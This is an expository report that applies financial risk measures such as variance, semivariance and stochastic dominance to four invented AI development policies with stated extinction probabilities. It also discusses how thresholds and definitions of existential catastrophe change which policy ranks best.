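# Downside-only risk measures and the choice of AI development policy

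## What a risk measure does, and how AI policies can be compared with one

An artificial intelligence (AI) development policy is a company's or government's decision about how fast, and under what conditions, to develop more capable AI. Many researchers fear that advanced AI could lead to human extinction, and many expect that it could make the world far richer and healthier. Finance deals with uncertain outcomes using risk measures, which are rules that turn a probability distribution (a list of possible outcomes with the chance of each) into one number. Some risk measures, such as variance, count both unusually good and unusually bad outcomes, while downside risk measures count only the bad ones. The choice between the two kinds can change which AI policy looks safer.

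Somebody has to estimate how likely a catastrophe is before a risk measure can be applied, because the measure only weighs the probabilities it is given. Two people can agree on every detail of the measure and still reach opposite conclusions if one puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 20%. In *Portfolio Selection*, the article that founded the modern theory of investment, Markowitz (1952) separated forming beliefs about future returns from choosing a portfolio based on those beliefs. He dealt only with the choice, apart from a page of advice near the end suggesting that investors use statistics to produce tentative figures and then have people with practical judgment adjust them for whatever the formal computations leave out. Investors have decades of share prices to start from, but nobody has a comparable record of worlds that did and did not survive advanced AI, so estimates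 of catastrophe have to rely much more on judgment.

### Variance and the objection to it

The simplest summary of a distribution is its mean, the average outcome with each outcome weighted by its probability. Markowitz argued that investors should also consider variance, treating a high mean as desirable and a high variance as undesirable. An investor who looks only at the mean will put all their money into the share with the highest expected return and will never have a reason to diversify, although diversifying is plainly sensible.

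Variance is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean. If a share returns either 0% or 20% in a year, with even odds, the mean is 10% and each outcome lies 10 percentage points away from it, so the variance is 10 squared, or 100. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is 10 percentage points here and is in the same units as the returns. People in finance usually call it volatility.

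In the same year, the British economist A. D. Roy started from a different concern, economic survival. *Comment* (2009), a short note on the "safety-first" principle, describes his rule as picking the portfolio with the smallest probability of disaster. Under that rule, it makes no difference how good the good outcomes are.

A return 10 points above the mean adds exactly as much to the variance as a return 10 points below it, though no investor minds the two equally. Estrada (2025), in *Volatility*, gives the example of the software company Oracle, whose shares had an annual volatility of 91.7% between 1995 and 2004. Most of that volatility came from 1999, when the shares returned 289.8%. An investor ranking shares by volatility would have rated Oracle extremely risky, largely because its price had nearly quadrupled.

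Markowitz recognized the problem in his 1959 book, which has a chapter on semivariance. Semivariance averages squared deviations, as variance does, but counts the deviation as zero for any outcome above the mean or a chosen target. When he received the Nobel prize in 1990, he said that semivariance "seems more plausible than variance as a measure of risk". He had nevertheless built his theory on variance, for reasons of "cost, convenience, and familiarity".

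Estrada (2007), in *Mean-Semivariance Optimization*, explains the first two of those reasons. On the computers of the 1950s, finding the best portfolios by semivariance took two to four times as long as by variance. It also required more information, because which years count as bad depends on the mix of shares. Estrada shows this with American and Japanese share indexes from 1997 to 2006. A portfolio with 80% in the American index lost money in 2000, 2001 and 2002, while one with 90% in the Japanese index lost money in those years and in 1997 and 1998. The calculation may therefore have to start again each time the mix changes. None of this is an obstacle when choosing among a handful of policies with two or three possible outcomes each.

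During the 1970s economists extended the idea from single portfolios to whole markets. In *Downside Risk*, Ang, Chen and Xing credit Bawa and Lindenberg (1977) with downside beta, which measures how strongly one thing's results move with a benchmark's when the benchmark does badly.

For ordinary shares, switching from variance to a downside measure often changes little. Estrada's 2025 article ranks the stock markets of 47 countries and 65 industries by volatility and then by seven downside measures. The rankings by volatility and by semideviation (the square root of semivariance) are almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation with the volatility ranking is lower for the largest fall from a peak (0.71) and for the share of months with a loss (0.66). Cesarone, Corradini and Giunta (2026), in *Semivariance and Semivolatility in Portfolio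 Selection*, tested seventeen investment strategies on the companies in two American share indexes. Replacing volatility with its downside counterpart made no significant difference to the Sharpe ratio, which is the extra return earned per unit of volatility. This fits with Estrada's result, although the Sharpe ratio counts gains as risk and so is not the measure most likely to favour a downside approach.

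Cesarone and colleagues point out that if outcomes fall symmetrically around the mean, the semideviation below the mean is a fixed fraction of the standard deviation, so both measures rank every option in the same order. The two measures can disagree only if outcomes are lopsided, and the outcomes of an AI policy with a small chance of extinction and a fair chance of enormous gains are extremely lopsided.

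Almost nobody seems to have applied downside-only risk measures to AI policy. A search of recent preprints found no study that computes a semivariance or a downside beta for an AI development policy, though the search could have missed work published elsewhere. The two nearest matches use similar vocabulary but do not compare ways of governing AI. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) discusses semivariance in reinforcement learning, where programs are trained by reward and a "policy" is the rule a program uses to pick its next action. *Downside Risk-Aware Equilibria for Strategic Decision-Making* (2025) applies downside measures to game theory, the study of choices that depend on what others choose, and states that its family of measures had not appeared in that field before.

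### Four invented policies

Because there are no published figures to apply the measures to, this report uses a single example throughout. It has one outcome scale, where 0 is human extinction and 100 is the world as it is today. An outcome of 0 is a catastrophe. The scale has no upper limit but stops at 0, so it leaves out any future worse than extinction.

| Policy | Possible outcomes | Mean |
|---|---|---|
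| Halt | 0.9% chance of 0; 99.1% chance of 100 | 99.1 |
| Limit | 5% chance of 0; 95% chance of 120 | 114 |
| Pace | 1% chance of 0; 79% chance of 120; 20% chance of 400 | 174.8 |
| Race | 20% chance of 0; 80% chance of 400 | 320 |

One can picture Halt as stopping the development of more capable AI. It still carries a small chance of catastrophe because other causes could lead to one. Limit allows modest uses of AI under weak safeguards. Pace lets development continue slowly, with safety work between the steps, and Race lets it continue at full speed. Each policy's mean is the sum of its outcome values, each multiplied by its probability. For Pace, the mean is 0.01 × 0 + 0.79 × 120 + 0.20 × 400 = 174.8.

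These numbers are invented to show how the measures can disagree. None of them, including the 20% for Race and the 1% for Pace, is a forecast. Halt and Pace have almost the same chance of catastrophe but very different prospects otherwise. Pace is better than Limit on any reasonable view, because it has a fifth of the danger, the same ordinary outcome and a chance of something much better. Ranking Limit as safer than Pace therefore counts against a measure. Race has by far the highest mean and also the highest chance of extinction.

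Taking a mean only makes sense if equal distances on the scale matter equally, so that the step from 100 to 200 is worth as much as the step from 0 to 100. An even chance of 200 or extinction is then exactly as good as today's world for certain. Many people would refuse that bet. They could object to the scale and say that 200 overstates how much better such a world would be, or they could accept the scale and say that risk deserves a penalty on top of the mean. Doing both may count the same worry twice.

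### How this differs from a share portfolio

An investor makes many bets, and the average result of a long series of independent bets settles near the mean. The AI transition happens only once. Race has a mean of 320, but its outcome will be either 0 or 400. The simplest argument for ranking policies by their means, that results average out over many bets, therefore fails here. Other arguments remain, such as the one from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. That theory requires choices to be consistent with one another, and it applies even to a gamble taken once.

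Extinction also rules out every later gamble and its gains, whereas a bad year in the stock market leaves something to invest the next year. The risk builds up quickly if a danger recurs. A world that faced Pace's 1% chance of catastrophe ten times would have about a 90% chance of surviving all ten, compared with about 11% for Race's 20%. A table that shows a single gamble is therefore complete only if numbers such as 100 and 400 already include what the survivors do afterwards.

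Investments and AI policies also differ in who bears the loss. A shareholder who dislikes a company's risks can sell the shares or hold many others too. Markowitz noted that a portfolio of sixty railway companies is still poorly diversified, because railways tend to do badly at the same time. Human extinction is the extreme case because it would affect everyone, so dividing AI development among many companies or countries would protect nobody from it. People who had no part in the choice and no share in the profits would lose as much as anyone else.

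### Which policy is safer, and which is better

People can use a risk measure in two ways, and mixing them up causes much confusion. The first is to use the measure alone, to rank policies by safety without considering their gains. Roy's rule is the plainest example. If disaster means catastrophe, the rule ranks the policies from safest to most dangerous as Halt (0.9%), Pace (1%), Limit (5%) and Race (20%).

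Such an answer can mislead anyone who takes it for a recommendation. Adding the same amount to every outcome leaves both variance and the semivariance below the mean unchanged, a property that Cesarone and colleagues list as shift invariance. An even chance of 20 or 40 therefore has the same variance as an even chance of 320 or 340. A policy certain to leave the world at 5 would be a disaster by any ordinary standard, but its variance would be zero, the lowest possible.

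Choosing the better policy requires weighing risk against the mean. Estrada's 2007 article lists the standard forms of the problem: minimize risk with no other condition, minimize risk subject to a required return, maximize return subject to a permitted level of risk, or maximize return adjusted for risk. If risk is measured by the chance of catastrophe, Halt is the best choice under the first form. Pace is the least risky policy with a mean of at least 150, and it also has the highest mean among policies with a chance of catastrophe no greater than 5%. If that limit is lowered to 0.95%, only Halt qualifies.

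The last form needs a risk penalty, written λ (lambda), which is the number by which one multiplies the risk measure before subtracting it from the mean:

score = mean − λ × risk

Suppose that risk is the chance of catastrophe in percentage points. With λ at 5, Race scores 320 − 5 × 20 = 220 and Pace scores 174.8 − 5 × 1 = 169.8, so Race ranks first. Pace ranks first once λ exceeds about 7.6, and Halt does once λ reaches 757. Limit never ranks first, because Pace has both a higher mean and a lower chance of catastrophe. A λ of 757 means that removing one chance in a thousand of catastrophe is worth giving up 75.7 points of the mean, about three-quarters of the distance between today's world and extinction. That is an extreme view, but somebody might hold it. The mean already counts that chance once, as an outcome of 0, and the penalty gives it extra weight.

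Standard deviation and variance always agree on which option is less risky, since squaring positive numbers keeps them in order. But they can rank options differently when the risk is multiplied by λ and subtracted from the mean. Suppose one option has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and another has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 20. If λ is 1, their scores are 90 and 130 using standard deviation, but 0 and −250 using variance, which reverses the order. A value of λ can therefore be interpreted only if one knows which measure it multiplies and in what units.

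In Markowitz's approach, the analyst works out which combinations of mean and risk are attainable, and the investor chooses how much risk to accept for a higher mean. This works for a person with savings, but an AI policy has no single investor to ask. People who agree on every probability in the table can still disagree about λ, and so about whether to choose Halt, Pace or Race.

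## Variance and semivariance when outcomes are lopsided

The choice of risk measure can matter as much as its weight, λ, and is easier to overlook. Pace is not the best of the four invented policies at any value of λ when the measure is variance, but it is the best over a very wide range of values when the measure is semivariance below a fixed target.

### Three formulas

Write X for the uncertain outcome, μ (mu) for its mean, T for a target that someone has chosen in advance, and E for the average over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Then:

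variance = E[(X − μ)²]

below-mean semivariance = E[min(X − μ, 0)²]

below-target semivariance = E[min(X − T, 0)²]

The expression min(X − μ, 0) is the smaller of X − μ and zero, so outcomes above the mean count as zero but are still included in the average. Averaging over only the bad outcomes would measure how bad they are but not how often they occur.

The share that returns 0% or 20% with even odds has a mean of 10% and a variance of 100. Only the 0% return lies below the mean, so the below-mean semivariance is half of 10 squared, or 50. Below-mean semivariance is half the variance for any symmetric distribution, because each side of the mean contributes half. If every option has symmetric returns, an investor who switches from variance to below-mean semivariance and doubles λ will give each option the same score as before.

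A fixed target breaks this link even for symmetric outcomes, because semivariance then also depends on where the target lies relative to the mean, as Cesarone and colleagues point out. A second share that returns −2% or 6% with even odds has a variance of 16, against 100 for the share above. But an investor who needs 5% will fall short half the time with either share, by 7 points with the second and 5 points with the first. The below-target semivariance is 24.5 for the second share and 12.5 for the first, so the ranking reverses.

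### Why the choice rarely matters for shares

The near-perfect match that Estrada found between volatility and semideviation comes from monthly dollar returns up to December 2024. The semideviation in that study counts returns below zero, not below the mean, so it is the square root of a below-target semivariance with the target at 0%. Pooling countries and industries, the rank correlations with volatility were:

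| Downside measure | Correlation with the volatility ranking |
|---|---|
| Value at risk (a loss that returns should exceed only in a small share of months) | 0.99 |
| Semideviation below zero | 0.97 |
| Expected loss (chance of a losing month times the average loss in one) | 0.96 |
| Average loss in losing months | 0.95 |
| Worst single month | 0.79 |
| Largest fall from a peak | 0.71 |
| Share of months with a loss | 0.66 |

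The average is 0.86. The top figure deserves little weight because Estrada calculated value at risk from the mean and the standard deviation, assuming that returns follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. A measure based mostly on volatility will naturally rank markets much as volatility does. The weakest correlation was only 0.29, for the share of losing months among the 24 emerging markets, and it was not statistically significant. That share measures how often a market loses money, not how widely its returns swing.

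The match for semideviation is less of an artefact. Monthly returns on a country's shares fall on both sides of a mean that is usually close to zero, so a market with large gains in some months tends to have large losses in others. The American market had a monthly volatility of 4.4% and a semideviation of 2.8%, while Turkey's figures were 14.6% and 8.6%. In both cases the semideviation is about 0.6 times the volatility, not far from the 0.71 that returns symmetric around zero would give, so either number is a fairly good guide to the other.

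Portfolios built with the two measures also perform similarly. Cesarone and colleagues used the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index to build one portfolio that minimized variance and another that minimized below-mean semivariance, updating both every month. Between 2010 and 2026 the first returned 10.07% a year with a volatility of 13.01%, and the second returned 9.93% with a volatility of 12.95%.

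This agreement depends on the shape of the returns. *Downside Loss Aversion and Portfolio Management* compares portfolios chosen by variance with portfolios chosen by a below-target measure. It finds that they differ little when returns are nearly normal but significantly when returns have large left tails, meaning that very bad results are more common than in a normal distribution.

### A gamble between catastrophe and one good outcome

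The simplest lopsided gamble has a probability p of catastrophe, at 0, and otherwise reaches a good outcome V. Halt, Limit and Race all have this form. The mean is (1 − p)V. Catastrophe lies (1 − p)V below the mean, and the good outcome lies pV above it, so the variance is

p × [(1 − p)V]² + (1 − p) × [pV]² = p(1 − p)V².

The below-mean semivariance omits the second term, which comes from the good outcome, leaving p(1 − p)²V². If the target T is no higher than V, only catastrophe falls short of it, by the full amount T, so the below-target semivariance is pT².

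Under the first two formulas, measured risk can fall as catastrophe becomes more likely. As the chance of catastrophe, p, rises from zero, the variance climbs until p reaches 1/2 and then falls back to zero, because a certain catastrophe involves no uncertainty. The below-mean semivariance starts falling earlier, at p = 1/3, because its slope with respect to p is (1 − p)(1 − 3p)V², which is positive below 1/3 and negative between 1/3 and 1. The table shows how the figures change with p for a policy like Race, with V at 400 and the target at 100, the value of today's world.

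| Chance of catastrophe | Variance | Below-mean semivariance | Below-target semivariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,584 | 1,568 | 100 |
| 20% | 25,600 | 20,480 | 2,000 |
| 33.3% | 35,556 | 23,704 | 3,333 |
| 50% | 40,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 14,400 | 1,440 | 9,000 |

Judged by below-mean semivariance, a policy with a 90% chance of killing everyone is safer than one with a 1% chance. By the same measure, a coin flip between extinction and 400 is slightly safer than Race. This happens because the mean falls as extinction becomes more likely. When extinction is the likely result, the mean is already close to 0, so extinction is only slightly below it.

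Both formulas also contain V², so a better good outcome raises measured risk even when the chance of catastrophe stays the same. With p at 1%, raising V from 120 to 400 multiplies both the variance and the below-mean semivariance by about eleven. Variance counts gains as risk by design. People usually adopt semivariance to avoid this, but the below-mean version only partly succeeds, because a larger gain raises the mean and so increases the distance from the mean to every outcome below it.

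Dropping the upper half of the variance also changes little when p is small. In a two-outcome gamble, the below-mean semivariance is (1 − p) times the variance, or 95% of the variance for Limit. The good outcome is so likely that it is close to the mean, so nearly all the variance comes from the catastrophe.

The below-target formula, pT², has neither problem. It rises steadily with p and does not contain V at all.

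### The four policies

Applied to the invented policies, the three formulas give the following figures, rounded to whole numbers.

| Policy | Variance | Below-mean semivariance | Below-target semivariance (target 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 89 | 88 | 90 |
| Limit | 684 | 650 | 500 |
| Pace | 12,821 | 2,678 | 100 |
| Race | 25,600 | 20,480 | 2,000 |

All three measures rank Halt as the least risky policy and Race as the most risky, but they differ on Pace. Variance makes Pace look almost nineteen times as risky as Limit, and below-mean semivariance makes it look about four times as risky. Only below-target semivariance ranks Pace as less risky than Limit.

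Most of Pace's below-mean semivariance comes from its most likely outcome, which is better than the world today. That outcome has a value of 120 and a 79% chance of happening, but the 20% chance of 400 raises the mean to 174.8, which is 54.8 higher. The outcome therefore contributes 0.79 × 54.8², or about 2,372, to the total of 2,678. Extinction contributes only about 306.

Suppose a government could remove the good tail from Pace, turning every outcome of 400 into 120. The policy would then have a 1% chance of 0 and a 99% chance of 120. Nobody would be safer, and a fifth of the time the world would be much worse off. Yet the variance would fall from 12,821 to 143 and the below-mean semivariance from 2,678 to 141, while the below-target semivariance would stay at 100.

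We can show that Pace is better than Limit without choosing a risk measure or a λ. One policy stochastically dominates another if its chance of ending at or below each level on the scale is never higher, and is lower for at least one level. Pace has a 1% chance of ending at 0, compared with 5% for Limit, and an 80% chance of ending at 120 or below, compared with 100% for Limit. Both are certain to end at 400 or below. Pace therefore dominates Limit. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, call this relation first-degree dominance and note that everyone who prefers larger outcomes will choose the dominant option, however much they like or dislike risk.

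Dominance ranks only one of the six pairs of policies, Pace and Limit. Halt has a slightly lower chance of extinction than Pace but no chance of an outcome above 100, so neither dominates the other. Race does worse than Pace at 0 but better at 120, so dominance does not rank them either. Dominance can therefore be used to test a risk measure but not to replace one.

Karl Borch, a Norwegian insurance theorist, used a similar example in 1969 to argue that nobody should take the mean-variance method seriously. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, illustrate his argument with two lottery tickets. Ticket A pays 25 or −5 and ticket B pays 45 or −5, each with even odds. B is obviously better. But A has a mean of 10 and a variance of 225, while B has a mean of 20 and a variance of 625. The tickets score the same if λ is 0.025, and A scores higher if λ is any larger.

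Borch concluded that it is impossible to trade mean against variance in a rational way. Johnstone and Lindley think this goes too far. In their reading, the example shows that no one can be indifferent between every pair of gambles with those means and variances, which still allows someone to be indifferent between some such pairs. They also recount a reply that Baron published in 1977. Someone who decides by mean and variance alone, whatever the shape of the gamble, must have a quadratic utility function. A utility function assigns a value to each outcome, and under expected utility theory a person picks the option with the highest average value. The quadratic kind can be written as

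u(x) = 2ax − x².

The function's expected value depends only on the mean and the variance, so the method is consistent after all. However, the function rises only until x reaches a, then falls. If the peak is at 200, for example, an outcome of 400 has a utility of 0, the same as extinction. Someone with that utility function would indeed prefer Limit to Pace. This defense of variance as coherent therefore works only for people who think that the world can become too good.

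### Trading risk against the mean

A flaw in the risk measure might not distort the ranking by full score, mean − λ × risk, because Pace's mean is 60.8 points higher than Limit's and could outweigh the inflated risk. Whether it does depends on λ. The table shows which policy scores highest.

| Measure | Halt is best | Limit is best | Pace is best | Race is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | λ above 0.025 | 0.0083 to 0.025 | never | below 0.0083 |
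| Below-mean semivariance | above 0.029 | never | 0.0082 to 0.029 | below 0.0082 |
| Below-target semivariance | above 7.6 | never | 0.076 to 7.6 | below 0.076 |

Each boundary is the value of λ at which two scores are equal. Race and Pace, for instance, differ by 145.2 in mean and by 1,900 in below-target semivariance, so their boundary is 145.2 divided by 1,900, or about 0.076.

With variance, Pace beats Limit only if λ is below 0.005 and beats Race only if λ is above 0.011. No value of λ meets both conditions, so a person who starts out unconcerned about risk and gradually becomes more cautious will move from Race to Limit and then to Halt without ever choosing Pace, the only policy that combines low danger with a large possible gain. They will choose Limit even though Pace dominates it.

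λ means something different on each row, so the ratio of the largest to the smallest λ at which Pace wins is more useful than the raw values. That ratio is between three and four for below-mean semivariance. For below-target semivariance it is about a hundred, so people with widely different degrees of caution would all choose Pace. The below-target thresholds are the same as the 7.6 and 757 found earlier with the chance of catastrophe as the measure, but in different units, because extinction is the only outcome below 100 in the example and each percentage point of extinction risk adds 100 to the below-target semivariance.

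Below-mean semivariance picks the sensible policy, Pace, over its range of λ only because the list of policies leaves out the most alarming alternatives, so the measure is not trustworthy. At λ = 0.02, it correctly ranks Pace first and gives Race a score of 320 − 0.02 × 20,480, or about −90. But a policy certain to cause extinction has a mean and semivariance of 0, so it scores 0 and ranks above Race. Variance does even worse, since any λ above about 0.014 gives certain extinction a higher score than Pace.

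Ogryczak and Ruszczyński repair part of this by replacing the semivariance with its square root, the semideviation, and using a weaker standard called second-degree dominance. One option dominates another if its average shortage, counting outcomes above the target as zero, is no larger for every possible target and smaller for some. Everyone who prefers larger outcomes and dislikes risk will then prefer the dominant option. They prove that the score mean − λ × semideviation never ranks a dominated option strictly above the one that dominates it if λ is at most 1.

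Among the four policies, Race scores about 177 and Pace about 123 when λ is 1. Pace overtakes Race only when λ reaches 1.59, and Halt overtakes Pace at 1.79. The limit on λ that rules out absurd rankings therefore also prevents the measure from being cautious enough to reject a 20% chance of extinction when the alternative outcome is 400. A large gain is what makes the AI case unusual, so a method that works only with modest gains is not much help, even if the invented figure of 400 is too large.

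A fixed target needs no such limit on λ. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński credit Porter with showing in 1974 that the mean combined with fixed-target semivariance is consistent with stochastic dominance. When an outcome improves, its squared shortfall from 100 shrinks or stays at zero, and the target does not move. Shifting probability from worse outcomes to better ones therefore always raises the mean and never raises the measured risk.

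The result still depends heavily on the probabilities. If Race's chance of catastrophe is 2% instead of 20%, its mean rises to 392 and its below-target semivariance drops to 200, only 100 more than Pace's. Pace then wins only if λ is between about 2.2 and 7.6, and it never wins if Race's chance of catastrophe is below about 1.3%. Under the other two measures, Pace never wins even at 2%. Race's variance is then 3,136, about a quarter of Pace's, and with below-mean semivariance Race ranks first until λ is near 0.1, where Halt takes over.

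Two officials who both use below-target semivariance with λ at 1 can therefore disagree. For an official who believes racing carries a 20% chance of extinction, Pace scores 74.8 and Race scores −1,680. For one who believes the chance is 2%, Race scores 192 and easily beats Pace. Either would be wrong to accuse the other of caring too little or too much about safety.

### What trading the mean against below-target risk amounts to

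A natural worry about any downside measure is that it throws away the benefits of AI. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn published a result in 1977 that shows when this worry is justified. Kaplan (2011), in *A Primer on Quantitative Risk Measures*, sets it out with a utility function that, for the squared case, reads

u(x) = x − λ × max(T − x, 0)².

Above the target, the second term is zero and the utility of an outcome is just the outcome itself. Below the target, a penalty grows with the square of the shortfall. Taking the average of both sides gives

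E[u(X)] = mean − λ × below-target semivariance.

The right-hand side is the score from the previous comparison. Anyone who ranks policies by that score is therefore maximizing expected utility with a function that is straight above the target and bends downward below it. Gains above the target count in full, so if Pace's best outcome were 500 instead of 400, its score would rise by 20 points (a 20% chance of 100 more), whatever the value of λ.

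No similar derivation is available for the below-mean version. Kaplan remarks that this version captures the idea that only the left-hand side of a distribution is risky, but that expected utility theory does not motivate it. A utility function has to give an outcome the same value in every gamble, while the below-mean penalty depends on each gamble's mean. An outcome of 120, for example, is above Limit's mean and below Pace's, so it is penalized under Pace but not under Limit.

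Writing the score as a utility function also makes λ easier to judge. With the target at 100, extinction has a utility of −10,000λ, so the drop from today's world to extinction is 1 + 100λ times as large as the rise from 100 to 200. Pace scores highest of the four policies when this ratio is between about 8.6 and 758. A person who would put the ratio at 50 or 100 should therefore choose Pace, and one who would put it at 3 should choose Race.

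Some evidence exists on how people weigh losses against gains, though it concerns money. In *Two-Piece Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, Fishburn and Kochenberger (1978) collected 30 utility functions that earlier researchers had derived by questioning individuals, including a grain farmer, a college professor and two contractors. Utility was generally steeper below the target than above it, and the median ratio of the two slopes was about 4.8. Applying that ratio to the outcome scale would give a λ of 0.038, and Race would win. That is a poor reason to race, because the people in these studies were thinking about profits and losses they expected to survive.

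Managers, at least, seem to treat ruin differently from ordinary losses. The exponent in Fishburn's general formula need not be 2. Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, explain that an exponent of 0 gives the chance of missing the target, 1 gives the average shortfall, and 2 gives below-target semivariance. An exponent below 1 describes someone who prefers to gamble when facing a loss, and one above 1 describes someone who avoids gambling. To estimate the exponent, they asked managers to choose between, for example, a certain loss of $10 and an even chance of losing nothing or $20. They multiplied the sums by up to 100,000 for managers deciding on behalf of a company.

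Of the 224 managers who gave usable answers, 71% preferred to gamble when the losses were survivable, so squaring the shortfall would misdescribe most of them. The researchers then told 75 managers that losing $20 million on a single choice could bankrupt their firm, and 64% switched to avoiding risk. Extinction is much more like bankruptcy than like a survivable loss, which gives some support to an exponent above 1, although managers survive a bankruptcy and can look for another job.

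In the four-policy example, every shortfall is either 0 or 100, so changing the exponent only changes the units of λ and doesn't affect the ranking. The exponent would matter if a policy might leave the world damaged but not extinct. With a target of 100, an outcome of 60 counts for 40% as much as extinction if the exponent is 1, and 16% as much if it is 2. Choosing the target raises larger problems, and so does replacing it with a fixed share of the worst cases, as expected shortfall does.

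Cumova and Nawrocki (2014), in *Portfolio optimization in an upside potential and downside risk framework*, call the straight line above the target the major disadvantage of below-target measures. Most of the functions that Fishburn and Kochenberger collected were concave above the target, meaning that each further gain was worth less than the one before. With a straight line, a big enough prize can outweigh any risk of catastrophe short of certainty. If λ is 1, Race ranks above Pace once Race's good outcome exceeds about 2,600, even though Race still carries a 20% chance of extinction. No finite λ rules out such a result, so anyone who finds it unacceptable has to let the value of gains level off, for instance with a utility function that has an upper bound.

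Gains above the target stop counting if someone uses the below-target measure alone and picks the policy with the lowest figure. This is equivalent to deleting the x in front of the penalty, which leaves a utility function that is flat above the target. *A Characterization of the n-th Degree Bounded Stochastic Dominance* (2022) describes a related effect in dominance rules based only on shortfalls from targets within a limited range. Under such rules, further gains above the top of the range add no value.

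On the outcome scale, a planner who only minimized below-target semivariance would choose Halt (90) over Pace (100). The planner would also be indifferent between Pace and a version of it in which every outcome of 400 becomes 120. The two versions are equally dangerous, since both carry a 1% chance of extinction, but semivariance gives the planner no reason to prefer the one that keeps a one-in-five chance of the best outcome.

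## Where the threshold is set: a target level or a tail percentage

Every downside measure needs a threshold that separates bad outcomes from the rest, and its user has to choose one. The threshold can be a fixed level on the outcome scale, such as a target, or a fixed share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. This choice can change which policy is preferred, even when the probabilities stay the same. A planner who minimizes below-target semivariance picks Halt if the target is 100, Pace if it is 104, and Race if it is 240.

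### Raising the target

The table gives the below-target semivariance of the four policies for a range of targets.

| Target | Halt | Pace | Limit | Race | Order from safest to riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 100 | 500 | 2,000 | Halt, Pace, Limit, Race |
| 120 | 526 | 144 | 720 | 2,880 | Pace, Halt, Limit, Race |
| 150 | 2,680 | 936 | 1,980 | 4,500 | Pace, Limit, Halt, Race |
| 200 | 10,270 | 5,456 | 8,080 | 8,000 | Pace, Race, Limit, Halt |
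| 400 | 90,630 | 63,536 | 82,480 | 32,000 | Race, Pace, Limit, Halt |

The order stays the same for any target up to 100, because extinction is the only outcome that falls short. Under Halt, survivors live at exactly 100, so with any higher target survival, which has a 99.1% probability, also counts as a shortfall. Pace becomes safer than Halt at a target of about 103. Race becomes safer than Halt at about 178 and the safest of all four policies at about 235. Pace is safer than Limit at every target, because it dominates Limit.

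With the target at 400, extinction falls short by 400 and today's world by 300. Once these shortfalls are squared, today's world counts as 56% as bad as extinction. A guarantee of today's world therefore gets the same risk score as a gamble with a 56% chance of extinction and a 44% chance of 400.

Once the target is at least as high as the best possible outcome, the measure no longer ignores any part of the distribution above the target, and

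below-target semivariance = variance + (T − μ)².

For Race, that is 25,600 + (400 − 320)², or 32,000. The second term grows with T, so a high enough target makes the measure rank policies by their means, as someone who ignored risk would. Using the full score, mean − λ × risk, does not fix this. With the target at 400, Race has both the highest mean and the lowest measured risk, so it scores highest at every λ.

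A steeper penalty for large shortfalls helps Pace only a little. In Fishburn's general formula, the exponent has to rise from 2 to about 4 before Pace looks as safe as Race at a target of 400.

### Whether a stalled world is a catastrophe

A target of 400 has much the same effect as the best-known definition of existential risk. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) counts a risk as existential if it could wipe out Earth's intelligent life too early or cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". One of his four classes is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible. He considers this comparable in seriousness to extinction. One of his examples is a stable global regime that blocks further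 technological change, which nearly describes Halt if Halt lasts forever.

His reason is how much humanity would lose. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people, there could be at least 10¹⁶ more human lives. But a stalled civilization could stay on Earth for the same billion years and have most of those lives, so that figure doesn't show that stagnation is nearly as bad as extinction. The argument depends on Bostrom's larger estimates, such as 10³⁴ years of human life in the parts of the universe that people could reach, or on much better lives than people have now. If the best future is that much larger than today's world, the target on the outcome scale should be far above 400. At a target of 4,000, today's world counts as 95% as bad as extinction.

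Bostrom turns the definition into a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Only the probability of falling below the threshold matters, which corresponds to an exponent of 0 in Fishburn's formula. If today's world counts as OK, Halt ranks first under maxipok, with a 0.9% chance of failure. If 100 is not OK but 120 is, Halt is certain to fail and Pace ranks first, with a 1% chance of failure. If even 120 counts as a stalled world, Pace has an 80% chance of failure and Race ranks first, despite its one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

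Much of Halt's poor score comes from the assumption that it never ends. Suppose the world halts and later switches to Pace, the whole 0.9% risk falls within the halt, and the delay itself loses no value. The below-target semivariance with a target of 400 is then about 64,400, almost the same as Pace's 63,536 and far below the 90,630 for a permanent halt. Someone who considers lost potential a catastrophe therefore has a strong reason to oppose a permanent halt, but a much weaker one to oppose a temporary halt.

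Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, questions this definition's use of "potential". If potential means the value of the best future still possible, almost nothing destroys it. She imagines a worldwide dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of falling. The best future remains possible, so humanity has lost no potential in that sense, yet most people who worry about existential risk would call the takeover a catastrophe. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She does not insist on a particular fraction, and mentions both 90% and 50% as reasonable.

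Under this definition, what counts as a catastrophe depends partly on what people expect. If someone expects Pace, with its mean of 174.8, a world stuck at 100 loses 43% of the expected value, which is too little to qualify under either fraction. For someone who expects Race's 320, the loss is 69%, so the same world is a catastrophe at the 50% mark. Below-mean semivariance had a similar problem, because improving the good outcome made every other outcome look worse.

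Greaves also describes a way of treating a great future as a gain that people might miss. A person could reasonably call setting up the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet an "existential eucatastrophe", the term Ord and Cotton-Barratt proposed for the opposite of an existential catastrophe. The same person need not call never settling space a catastrophe, because it is the absence of an event. On that view the 400 belongs to the upside, and a downside measure should ignore a failure to reach it.

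The choice of target also depends on moral theory. Greaves points out that extinction is enormously bad if one adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, but that it is less clear what follows from person-affecting views, which judge outcomes by how they affect particular people. People who never come to exist are hard to count as victims of a stalled world. People alive now could still miss out on cures and wealth, so a person-affecting view might support a target somewhat above 100, but hardly one based on 10³⁴ years of life.

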